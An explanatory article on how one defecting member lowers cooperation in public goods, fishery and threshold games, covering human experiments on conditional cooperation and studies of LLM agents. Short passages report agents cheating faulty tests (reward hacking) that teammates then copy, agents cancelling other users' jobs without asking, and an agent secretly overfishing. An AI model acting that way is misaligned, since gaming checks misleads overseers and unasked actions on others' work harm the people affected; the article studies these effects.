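# How one defecting AI agent erodes cooperation in a group, and what stops it

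## What does it mean for one member of a group to defect?

In a social dilemma, each member of a group does better by contributing less, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Clean air, fish stocks and volunteer work are textbook cases. A defector is a member who takes the action that is better for itself and worse for the group, and a free-rider is a defector who benefits from a good that the others provided. Economists and psychologists have studied such groups in the laboratory for decades, mostly with students and small sums of money. In the last few years, researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI systems as participants.

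Many people in these experiments give only as long as others do, so a group with one defector may lose much more than the defector's missing share. A simple game illustrates how much more.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player holds some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used a standard version with four players and 20 tokens each:

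> payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

Each token put in the pot is multiplied by 1.6 and divided among four players, so each player receives 0.4 tokens. Economists call this 0.4 the marginal per-capita return.

If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pot holds 80 and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens, the pot holds 60 and each player receives 0.4 × 60 = 24. The defector also has the 20 it kept, so it ends with 44.

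| Choices | Pot | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 80 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 60 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody gives | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

The defector gains 12 tokens by defecting, and each of the other three loses 8. Whatever the others do, a player keeps the full value of each token it holds back and gets only 0.4 back from each token it gives. A lone contributor among three free-riders would end with 8 tokens instead of 20. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice against every possible choice by the others. If players care only about their own earnings, theory predicts that nobody gives anything and all four end with 20 tokens when they could have had 32.

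If the game is repeated a known number of times, the prediction is still that nobody gives. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so nobody gives. Giving in the second-to-last round to encourage others to give in the last is therefore pointless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

The dilemma exists only within a certain range of returns. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition that the factor multiplying the pot must lie between 1 and the number of players. With four players, that puts the marginal per-capita return between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25, giving leaves the group as a whole worse off, and above 1, even a selfish player would give.

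People don't behave as the theory predicts. In the early experiments surveyed in *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), contributions in a single round were usually 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group. Some players gave everything, some gave nothing, and others gave an amount in between. Contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds. In an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas that Ledyard reports, average contributions fell from 51% of tokens in the first round to 37% in the tenth. Most of that drop came from games with a low return. Contributions fell from 43% to 17% at a marginal per-capita return of 0.3, but only from 60% to 57% at 0.75.

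The return on contributions seems to matter from the first round. *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, a study with 5,220 participants, relates first-round contributions to how far the return exceeds the minimum needed to create a dilemma in a group of that size.

Fischbacher and Gächter saw contributions decline in all six of their sessions, even though every participant had first correctly answered ten control questions about the rules. They reshuffled the groups after each round, so participants had little chance to build a reputation or retaliate against a particular person. The decline comes largely from how people respond to what they expect others to give, and it can happen even if no one is wholly selfish.

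### Shared stocks and shared targets

Two other games recur in this research, and a defector does its harm differently in each.

In a commons game, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows, and that collapses if they take too much. The best-known version for AI is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built around a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. What remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit, and if the stock drops below 5 tons the fishery is gone for good. Five fishers can take 10 tons each, every month, indefinitely. (The same rules also run as a pasture with sheep and as a river that factories pollute.)

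If one fisher takes 30 tons while the other four take 10 each, 30 tons remain and grow to only 60. The five would need 70 tons to repeat their catch the next month. The greedy fisher loses future income along with everybody else, so even a purely selfish player has some reason for restraint, as Piatti and colleagues point out. Overfishing is still tempting because all five share the loss. Starting from a full lake, each ton a fisher takes beyond the sustainable 50 removes two tons from the next month's stock, so the fisher gains one ton now and loses only 0.4 tons from an equal share of the next month's stock.

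A threshold game gives the group a target to reach. In the usual version, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, players keep what they have left; otherwise, they lose it all with some announced probability. The game began as a model of climate protection. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups in the original experiment reached the target, even when failure carried a 90% risk of losing everything.

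The target changes the incentives. At that 90% risk, if the other five players contribute 100 units between them, a player who adds the missing 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who adds nothing has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. Contributing is now in the player's own interest, provided that the others contribute too. If they won't, the player's contribution is wasted. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that exactly meeting the target can be stable only when the risk is at least one half, and that universal refusal is also stable at any risk below 100%. The players' problem is therefore partly one of coordination, and much less a plain conflict between self-interest and the group.

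It also makes the group vulnerable to a small shortfall by one player. If one player gives 18 units instead of 20 and nobody makes up the difference, the fund reaches only 118, and at a 90% risk the group's expected earnings fall from 120 units to about 12. The player who fell short loses nearly as much as the rest. The damage is the same whether that player gambled that someone else would cover the shortfall or simply made a mistake.

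### AI agents as members of a group

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM that chooses actions in an environment, often over many rounds. In a laboratory game, that environment is simple. Huynh and colleagues, for example, gave each of six agents the rules and the full record of everyone's past contributions, asked how much it would contribute, and repeated this for ten rounds. They tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When they mixed two models in a group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail if the other members had contributed exactly their fair share. Groups that had contributed more than their fair share could make up for the loss.

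Outside the laboratory, agents act through software tools on behalf of particular people, and they run into each other over things that are in short supply. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four simulated settings of this kind:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent that submits jobs overnight, all drawing on one budget for the use of AI models that is too small for everything they want to run.
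- Patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a clinic whose calendar is already full, so that each new booking displaces someone.
- Personal assistants fill a shared food order under a spending cap, or divide the price of a group's lodging.
- Four programmers' agents each try to get a repair into a common code base before a release deadline, with too little testing capacity for all of them.

Groups of agents did worse here than a single agent serving everybody. With the shared research budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single coordinator achieved 64%.

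That gap doesn't measure defection, because much of the trouble was that agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and an idle agent has not taken anything for its user. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, but episodes in which they did this usually ended with a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. The owner of a cancelled job could fairly object, but an action that leaves the group better off isn't defection in the sense used in these games.

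Agents can also share a piece of work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), teams of 4 or 16 agents worked on programming problems over three rounds. After each round, every agent could see a record of its teammates' submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Some problems had faulty tests that an agent could pass by cheating. This is called "reward hacking", which means earning the score without doing the task. One agent's cheat can affect its teammates even if none of them loses tokens, because they can see in the record how it works.

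### How one defector can lower the group's result

One member's defection can harm the group in three ways. Direct damage is the loss the defector's own action causes when nobody else changes behaviour. Reciprocal withdrawal occurs when others contribute less because they see or expect that someone is not contributing. Imitation occurs when others copy the defector because its action shows them how to defect or suggests that defecting is accepted.

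The four-player game shows how much the first two differ in size. The group earns 128 tokens with full cooperation and 80 with none, a difference of 48. A lone defector destroys 12 of those 48, a quarter, and can't destroy more as long as the other three keep giving. If they respond by cutting their contributions from 20 to 10, the pot falls to 30, each of them ends with 22, the defector ends with 32, and the group total drops from 116 to 98. If they stop contributing altogether, the group loses the rest of the surplus too. Three quarters of the possible loss therefore depends on how the cooperators react, and the fraction is higher in a larger group.

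The other two games have no such ceiling. One fisher can empty a lake, and one missing payment can make a threshold group fail, even if everyone else cooperates. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a fishery in which one agent secretly exceeds the agreed limits and the stock collapses even though the others keep to them. In the paper's tests of GPT-4.1-mini, four cooperative agents preserved the resource for all 12 rounds, while groups with one agent instructed to be uncooperative lasted 5.2 rounds on average. That average reflects both what the uncooperative agent took and how the other three responded, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the earlier collapse. One of the behaviours the paper lists, panic buying, is close to withdrawal by anticipation, because an agent grabs early for fear that others will.

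Only withdrawal and imitation are erosion of cooperation, because they are the only cases in which the other members become less cooperative. To detect erosion, a researcher has to look at what the other members do, not at the group's total. *One bad apple* (2015) separated the two effects in human groups. Selfish players gave less themselves, and they also lowered the contributions of conditional cooperators (people who give more when others do).

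Withdrawal and imitation are harder to distinguish, since both look like people giving less after seeing someone else give less. In *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, Bardsley and Sausgruber showed participants the contributions of a second group, whose choices had no effect on the participants' own earnings. That group's giving should influence people who take cues about normal behaviour, but not people who give only in return for benefits received. It did sway contributions, so imitation accounts for at least part of the pattern that economists usually attribute to reciprocity. Bardsley and Sausgruber also cite a study of a national bank, where employees shirked more in branches where their colleagues shirked. Shirking harmed the bank as a whole, so this local pattern is hard to explain as repayment in kind.

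The distinction matters because a remedy for one route may do nothing for another. A group can limit direct damage by capping what any member may take, aiming somewhat above its target, or removing the defector. These measures work even if the other members don't change their behavior.

To prevent withdrawal, a remedy must affect the cooperators. Withholding contributions is an imprecise way to respond to a free-rider, because each token a contributor withholds in the four-player game takes 0.4 from the defector and also 0.4 from each of the two other contributors. People may keep giving if they can respond more precisely, or if they have good reason to expect that others will give. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) surveys several such arrangements, including fines that players pay to impose on free-riders, expressions of disapproval, advice,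 and matching cooperators with one another.

When defection spreads by imitation, the group has to deal with the example being copied. In a team of programming agents, that could mean repairing the faulty test or keeping the shared record from showing a cheat as accepted work. Expelling the agent that cheated first would leave its method in the record for the others to read. Openness can have opposite effects here, since a public list of contributions may reassure members who would otherwise hold back, while a public list of successful submissions may teach them to cheat.

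## How does one free-rider pull down a group of conditional cooperators?

To calculate how far a group's giving falls after one member stops contributing, an economist has to know how much each person would give at every level of giving by the others. Ordinary play doesn't reveal this, because someone who gives 5 tokens may be a generous person who expects little from the others or a stingy one who expects a lot.

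### Asking for a whole schedule

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem with the strategy method. Forty-four students in Zurich played the four-player public goods game once, so nobody had a reputation to build. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table with how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

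The table could decide real payments. After everyone had answered, a four-sided die picked one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three had chosen 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth had written 5 in the row for 6, she gave 5 and the pot held 23. Students therefore had no reason to misstate their aims, and one who cared only about money should have written 0 in every row.

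Thirteen of the 44 wrote 0 in every entry. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose as the others gave more. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, a pattern that later papers call "triangle" cooperation. The remaining three fit none of these patterns.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the rest tended to contribute less than the others, and only about 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the contribution they responded to. Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that in repeated play, the contributions of these imperfect conditional cooperators would spiral downwards, at a speed that depended on who was in the group.

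The basic split between types has replicated well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: review and refinement*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and reclassified everyone under a single set of definitions, because the replications had not always used the same ones. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, and free-riding was frequent. Very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did.

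Their scheme relies on the correlation between a person's entries and the others' giving, which doesn't reflect how steeply the entries rise. Someone who adds one token for every five that the others add counts as a conditional cooperator, just like someone who matches token for token. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, sorted 232 Americans by this scheme and by another that separates strong from weak conditional cooperators. Under the first, 79% were conditional cooperators. Under the second, 40% were strong conditional cooperators, who match what others give, and 39% were weak ones, who give less than one token for each token from others. The second scheme is more useful for predicting a decline.

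### From one answer to ten rounds

A schedule that someone fills in once may be a poor guide to what they do over ten rounds, so Fischbacher and Gächter had the same 140 students complete the table and play ten rounds in the reshuffled groups. In every round the students also guessed how much the other three would give on average, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Three sessions began with the table and three with the ten rounds, and the order made no detectable difference to the schedules.

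Based on the students' tables, 55% were conditional cooperators, 23% were free-riders and 12% were triangle contributors. The other 10% fitted no type. Fischbacher and Gächter could predict each student's contribution from the student's table and stated belief. If a student expected the others to give 8, the prediction was the amount in that student's row for 8.

Actual contributions usually lay between that prediction and full matching, so the students were somewhat more cooperative than their own tables implied. This was especially true in the first five rounds, perhaps because some gave extra to encourage others. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, found a gap in the same direction in a two-player dilemma, where people chose more selfishly under the strategy method than in simultaneous play with equivalent beliefs. The tables may therefore exaggerate how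 far people undercut one another.

The stated beliefs followed a simple rule:

> new belief = 0.118 + 0.569 × old belief + 0.415 × what the others just gave on average

People revise their expectations a little under halfway towards what they have just seen. A student who expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 4 would expect about 7.5 in the next round. One bad round therefore does limited harm, but several in a row do much more.

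Contributions started at an average of 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round. People could have grown more pessimistic of their own accord, or they could have kept giving less than they expected others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter separated these two explanations by simulating the experiment with different kinds of artificial player.

| Simulated players give | They expect others to give | Result, starting from 8 tokens |
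|---|---|---|
| Exactly what they expect from others | The same as last round | Stays at 8 |
| Exactly what they expect from others | What the estimated belief rule implies | Almost stable |
| What the real students' schedules imply | The same as last round | Falls much faster than in the experiment |
| What the real students' schedules imply | What the estimated belief rule implies | Follows the experiment closely |
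| What one average schedule implies, for everybody | Either of the two | Falls in much the same way, but levels off near the end |

In the second row, where everyone gives exactly what they expect others to give, the belief rule alone could lower contributions by at most 14% over nine rounds. The steep declines appear only when the simulated players give less than they expect from others, as the real students did. Beliefs fell because contributions fell, and the players' slow updating of their beliefs delayed the decline.

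In the last row, every player follows the same middling schedule and none is a pure free-rider, yet cooperation decays almost as it did in the laboratory. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free-riders merely speed up the decline.

But the average schedule includes the 23% of students who wrote 0 in every row, so it understates what the other students would contribute. Simple arithmetic can correct for that.

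### The arithmetic of one defector

Start with the friendliest possible group, in which everyone except one permanent defector is a perfect matcher. Each matcher gives whatever the others gave on average in the previous round. In a group of *n* players, a matcher looks at *n* − 1 others. Of these, *n* − 2 are fellow matchers and one gives nothing, so:

> next contribution = current contribution × (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1)

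With four players, the matchers' contributions shrink by a third every round. If they start at 20 tokens, they give 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third and about 0.5 in the tenth. This happens even though no matcher wants to give less than the others. Each one matches the average of the other three players, which includes the defector but not the matcher's own contribution, so the average is always lower than what the matcher has just given. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents if they match the average in this way.

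In a group of ten with one defector, the factor is 8/9 and the matchers still give about 6.9 tokens in round 10. Larger groups hold up better when the number of defectors is fixed, but bigger groups from the same population will usually contain more defectors. Size helps little if the share of defectors stays the same. With three defectors among twelve players, the same proportion as one in four, each matcher gives 8/11 of what it gave the round before and reaches about 1.1 tokens by round 10.

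Slow updating helps more. If the matchers in the four-player group revise their beliefs by the estimated rule, instead of assuming that each round will repeat the last, they still give about 5 tokens in round 10. Without a defector, they would give about 18 under the same rule. With the defector, contributions fall for the same reason as before, but more slowly.

One person who ignores the defector can keep contributions from falling to zero. Suppose the group consists of the defector, two matchers and someone who always gives 20 tokens. Each matcher gives the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If both matchers start at 20, they drop to 13.3, 11.1 and 10.4, and eventually settle at 10, because the average of 20, 0 and 10 is 10.

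The steady contributor earns the least. The pot holds 40 tokens and returns 16 to each player, so the steady contributor ends each round with 16, the matchers with 26 each and the defector with 36. The steady contributor would have earned more if nobody had given anything, which may be one reason such people are rare.

Now replace the perfect matchers with the average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment:

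> contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

If all four players follow this schedule, their contributions settle where the schedule calls for the same amount the others gave, at 0.956/(1 − 0.425), or about 1.7 tokens each. If one of the four always defects, the average contribution each cooperator sees from the other players is two thirds of what each cooperator gives, and the cooperators settle at about 1.3 tokens each. The table shows what each cooperator gives on the way there, if everyone expects each round to repeat the last.

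| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matchers, no defector | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Perfect matchers, one defector | 20 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Average schedule, no defector | 20 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Average schedule, one defector | 20 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The defector causes the entire collapse in a group of perfect matchers, but nearly all of the collapse would happen without it in a group of average students. In the second round, the students' own tendency to give less than a full match lowers each contribution by 10.5 tokens, and the defector lowers it by another 2.8.

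Imperfect conditional cooperation decays even in a group without pure free-riders. Excluding the students who always gave zero, the average contribution schedule is roughly 1.24 + 0.55 × the others' average. Four players who follow this schedule settle at about 2.8 tokens each. If a defector replaces one of them, the other three settle at about 2.0.

A defector can greatly speed up a decline in cooperation that would have happened anyway. In a group of four people who always give 10% less than the others gave, each still gives 7.7 tokens in round 10. If a defector replaces one of them, the other three each give only 0.2 tokens by that round. Their contributions take three rounds to fall from 20 tokens to below 5, compared with 14 rounds in the group without a defector. That difference matters a great deal to a group whose project lasts ten rounds.

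The harm a defector does by leading others to withdraw therefore depends on how closely they match each other's contributions. Only 13 of Fischbacher and Gächter's 140 students were perfect matchers. Even at the 40% share of strong conditional cooperators that Eichenseer and Moser found, only about one in 39 random groups of four would consist entirely of them. So cooperation should decline in most groups of strangers even without a defector, and a free-rider's presence in a group that collapsed is weak evidence that the free-rider caused the collapse.

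### Do the players understand the game?

All this treats a schedule as a statement of what someone wants. A rival group of researchers thinks that many schedules are mistakes.

Games with computers challenge the idea that conditional cooperation comes from concern for others. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people played with computer partners, which have no welfare to be concerned about, and divided into the same types as in games with humans. Players who misunderstood the game also tended to cooperate more, and passing the standard control questions didn't guarantee understanding.

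*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a later, much larger test in Lausanne, in which 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for three computer players that contributed at random. 76% were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69% were with computers. Even the figure for computers is higher than the 62% average in Thöni and Volk's review of games with people. Participants contributed 89% as much to the computers as to the humans. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to the computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

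People who give to a computer may not be confused about the payoffs. They may be following habits from everyday life, or may not believe that their partners are really computers. The Lausanne paper considers both possibilities and makes the fair point that each would also make the results with human partners harder to interpret.

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided computer partners and removed the possible motives one at a time. In the standard version, participants responded to amounts their groupmates had chosen. In the second, people outside the group had chosen the amounts, so participants had no kindness or unkindness to repay. In the third, a computer generated the groupmates' contributions at random, which left no human example to follow. In the last, participants responded to random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution.

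Participants still gave more when the meaningless numbers were higher. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to such residual factors, mainly confusion and anchoring (the pull of any number in view). Dislike of unequal earnings accounted for about a quarter, conformity for a tenth, and reciprocity for almost nothing. The residual share was 59% when different people took part in the first and last versions, and 45% among participants who understood the instructions well.

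The result for reciprocity casts doubt on the usual explanation that contributors withdraw to retaliate against a free-rider. Bardsley and Sausgruber had attributed two thirds of the effect to reciprocity and one third to conformity, but they didn't separate out inequality or confusion. If Katuščák and Miklánek are right, those who cut back after meeting a free-rider are mostly reacting to the gap in earnings or to the contribution figure itself, and hardly at all to the free-rider's intentions.

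Confusion could also explain the decline over time. People who give by mistake may gradually learn from their earnings that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this on 237 published games with 17,940 participants, in which contributions began at 49% of the tokens on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. They reasoned that learning should be easier where a player's own choice accounts for more of the variation in their earnings. With group size *N* and marginal per-capita return *m* below 1, they measured that influence as:

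> influence = (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m* × (*N* − 1)]

In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, it is 0.6/1.8, or one third. Contributions did fall faster in games where influence was higher. In a separate experiment, players put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved, so they could not have been disappointed in one another. Where influence was 43%, contributions dropped from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Where it was 11% or 12%, they ended at just over 50%.

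This is good evidence that learning contributes to the decline, but weaker evidence that it explains all of it. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares a similar limited-information game with the standard one and concludes that simple learning can't produce the pattern of decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) explicitly told some participants which strategy maximises their own income and which maximises the group's. They found no significant effect on schedules, beliefs or contributions. If confusion were the main reason for giving, that information should have made people give less.

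In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training. The participants then gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types differed significantly between the two conditions. No more than 4% misunderstood the game, according to the study's own test question.

Two groups of critics objected. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74% of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment failed the 2016 study's question about whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. In their own question, Wang and colleagues fixed the total contributed by the others. People can know that giving nothing pays best in that case and still wrongly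 believe that their own choice will influence the others within the same round.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, and that the trained participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues maintain in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

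Each side has disproved the other's strongest claim. Confusion probably greatly inflates the share of people whom the strategy method classes as conditional cooperators, but some concern for others remains when people understand the game. Baader, Gächter and colleagues had participants play 64 dilemmas and estimated that most placed significant positive weight on other people's earnings. Conditional cooperation was more common when defecting gained a player less or cost the partner more, so Baader and colleagues regard it as the product of a person's preferences and the game's incentives rather than a fixed trait.

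We can calculate the decline from how players respond to each other's contributions, without knowing their motives. If a player gives two thirds of the previous amount because the others' average fell, the effect on the next round is the same whether that player is confused or is fair-minded and protesting.

Without a defector, however, fair-minded matchers would carry on giving, while confused players would still learn to give less, so expelling the defector wouldn't save a group of confused players. A defector could also speed up their learning. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions generally declined faster when experimenters showed players what their groupmates had earned, and in that setting a free-rider's high earnings show the others that they could earn more by giving less. The harm would then come more from players copying the free-rider than from players withdrawing their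 contributions in response to it. To measure how much of a decline one free-rider causes, experimenters have to place a selfish player in some groups and not in others.

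## Does one selfish member spoil a human group?

A selfish member makes the other people in a group give less, but the damage is gradual, and giving also declines in groups without such a member. The most direct test is *One bad apple*, for which de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel measured people's types before assigning them to groups. Many earlier studies identified free-riders by their behaviour in the game itself, which is unreliable because a conditional cooperator in a stingy group soon gives as little as a free-rider.

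### Groups with a known number of selfish members

A 2009 draft of *One bad apple* describes an experiment in which people first filled in an online table of how much they would contribute, depending on how much others gave. The researchers then invited back selfish people, who had entered zero or almost zero in every row, and people whose entries rose as others gave more. On a later day, 102 people played in groups of three, with the same partners for 15 rounds, 20 tokens a round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. Each group had zero, one, two or three selfish members, and the researchers told 16 of the 34 groups how many of each type they contained.

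| Selfish members in the group of three | Average contribution in round 1, composition known | Average contribution in round 1, composition unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 9.5 |
| One | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Two | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Three | 5.9 | 4.4 |

These averages include the selfish members' own contributions, which were not zero. Members of all-selfish groups still started by contributing 4 to 6 tokens each, so "selfish" here means a reluctant contributor rather than a permanent defector.

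When people knew their group's composition, they gave 9.1 tokens in groups with one selfish member and 16.0 in groups with none. About half of that gap existed before they learned the composition, when the same two sets of players gave 10.1 and 13.8 in a single round. The comparison also covers only three groups of one kind and five of the other. The draft concludes that cooperators need to know there are no selfish members among them. The published version instead finds that the results don't depend on whether people know the composition, which is the safer conclusion with so few groups.

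Selfish players gave less themselves and also lowered the contributions of conditional cooperators. In the published analysis, two selfish players did more harm than one. The effect on conditional cooperators seems to work through expectations. In the draft's basic analysis, they gave about one more token for each extra token they expected from the others. Once the analysis accounted for those expectations, the number of selfish groupmates made no clear difference, because people were responding to what their groupmates did.

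Contributions also declined in groups made up only of conditional cooperators, as imperfect conditional cooperation predicts. The draft attributes this decline to people reacting more strongly to disappointment than to pleasant surprise, but the evidence is thin. People cut their next contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token the others gave below expectations, and raised it by 0.054 for each token the others gave above them.

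### What members can see

After each round of this experiment, players learned their own earnings. They could work out how much the other two had given in total, but not how much each had given. So a selfish member can reduce giving even when nobody can tell who is being selfish.

Seeing individual contributions could make matters worse. If a player's three groupmates give 10 tokens each, the average is the same as if they give 15, 15 and 0. A player who matches the average would give the same amount to both groups, but one who resents the free-rider, or who takes the zero as permission to give nothing, would give less to the second.

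Weimann (1994), in *Individual Behavior in a Free Riding Experiment*, studied how players' contributions were affected by seeing how individuals behaved and by how much others contributed. Testing the effect of others' contributions requires an experiment, because people who plan to give little may assume that others will too, which would produce a correlation even if others had no influence on them. Bardsley and Sausgruber cite Weimann as evidence that low contributions by others cause people to contribute little. Information about individuals' behavior seems to have mattered less. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) list the experiment among those in which such information had no effect on contributions, although they also list studies that found positive and negative effects.

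*The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* comes closer to comparing contributions of 10, 10, 10 with 15, 15, 0. In one of its two experiments, researchers gave 96 people different information about a low contributor while controlling for the group's overall contributions. The paper reports that a bad apple reduced cooperation among both people who generally favour their own interests and those who favour joint ones.

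A much larger set of observations suggests that a visible free-rider reduces other people's giving only in proportion to how much less the free-rider gives. Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, reanalysed an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four. Nobody met the same person twice, and players saw what each groupmate had given. For each token less that one groupmate gave, a player gave about 0.19 tokens less to their new group in the next round. A groupmate who gave 0 instead of 10 had no more influence than one who gave 10 instead of 20, and the contributions of the other two groupmates barely altered the effect.

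Showing players one another's earnings may matter more than showing them one another's contributions. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reviews three experiments in which people played with fixed neighbours and saw those neighbours' payoffs. Cooperators with many defecting neighbours tended to switch to defection, but defectors with many cooperating neighbours did not switch to cooperation. In the paper's own fixed networks, players didn't see their neighbours' payoffs, and both cooperation and defection spread. The experiments differ in other ways, but visible payoffs are a plausible explanation, because defectors inclined to follow generous neighbours can see from those neighbours' payoffs how much they would lose by cooperating.

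### A ring of neighbours

Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2018), in *Does Heterogeneity Spoil the Basket?*, tested what happens when some members get no feedback or have less reason to give. They arranged people in rings of eight. Each person played a separate two-player public goods game with each of their two neighbours and could give up to 9 tokens in each game. The two games had separate budgets and payoffs.

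The researchers picked the two "bad apples" in each ring at random rather than for selfishness. In one version, these two got a return of 0.4 and 0.6 per token contributed in their two games, while everyone else got 0.6 and 0.8. In the other, they had normal returns but never learned what their neighbours gave or what they themselves had earned. Everyone knew the ring contained two such people, but not where they were.

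In rings without bad apples, which came from an earlier experiment by the same team, people gave an average of 3.48 tokens per game. The average fell to 2.86 with two low-return members and to 2.75 with two uninformed ones. The table shows who gave how much, and how much of the fall each kind of member accounts for. (The shares allow for the number of people of each kind. The bad apples were next to each other in half of the games and far apart in the rest, so there were on average three direct neighbours and three others.)

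| Member | Average with low-return bad apples | Share of the fall | Average with uninformed bad apples | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two bad apples | 2.22 | 51% | 3.01 | 16% |
| Their direct neighbours | 2.77 | 43% | 2.58 | 46% |
| Everyone else | 3.38 | 6% | 2.74 | 38% |

The low-return members gave the least, and their neighbours then gave less too. In games that involved no low-return member, contributions stayed close to the normal level for eight rounds, then averaged about half a token below it in rounds 9 to 12. The effect could spread around the ring because what happened in one of a person's two games affected what they gave in the other. If the left-hand neighbour gave one token less, a person's next contribution on that side fell by about 0.28 tokens, and their contribution on the other side fell by about 0.07.

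The uninformed members, by contrast, gave the most, and the people who could see everything cut back. Angelovski and colleagues interpret this as exploitation, since an uninformed neighbour can't notice or respond to a low contribution. However, the uninformed members' direct neighbours gave only slightly less than people further away, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The possibility that a neighbour was uninformed may have been enough to discourage giving. Visibility exposes free-riders, but it also encourages people to contribute in the hope that a partner will notice and reciprocate.

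### How far does the effect travel?

Fowler and Christakis report that low giving spread further than it did in the ring experiment. Suppose that Ann gives little in a group with Ben, Ben then plays with Carla, and Carla then plays with Dan. In their reanalysis, each token that Ann withheld lowered Ben's next contribution by 0.19 tokens. It lowered Carla's contribution one round later by 0.07 tokens, although Carla had never seen what Ann did. Dan's contribution also fell, by 0.06 tokens, but only in a version of the game in which players could pay to punish one another. Without punishment, the effect on Dan was 0.03 tokens and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

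Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that a player's generosity or selfishness affected direct neighbours but did not spread beyond them. Each game had 24 players and lasted ten rounds, and each player kept the same five neighbours throughout. In 30 games, computer programs secretly took four of the places and gave either everything or nothing in every round. Nearly every human player had exactly one program as a neighbour. People gave more when that program gave everything and less when it gave nothing.

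In another 20 games, Suri and Watts grouped four fully contributing programs into two pairs, which left some people two steps from the nearest program. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human games, so generosity didn't spread past the programs' direct neighbours. Suri and Watts didn't repeat this test with programs that gave nothing, so they didn't show whether selfishness would spread further.

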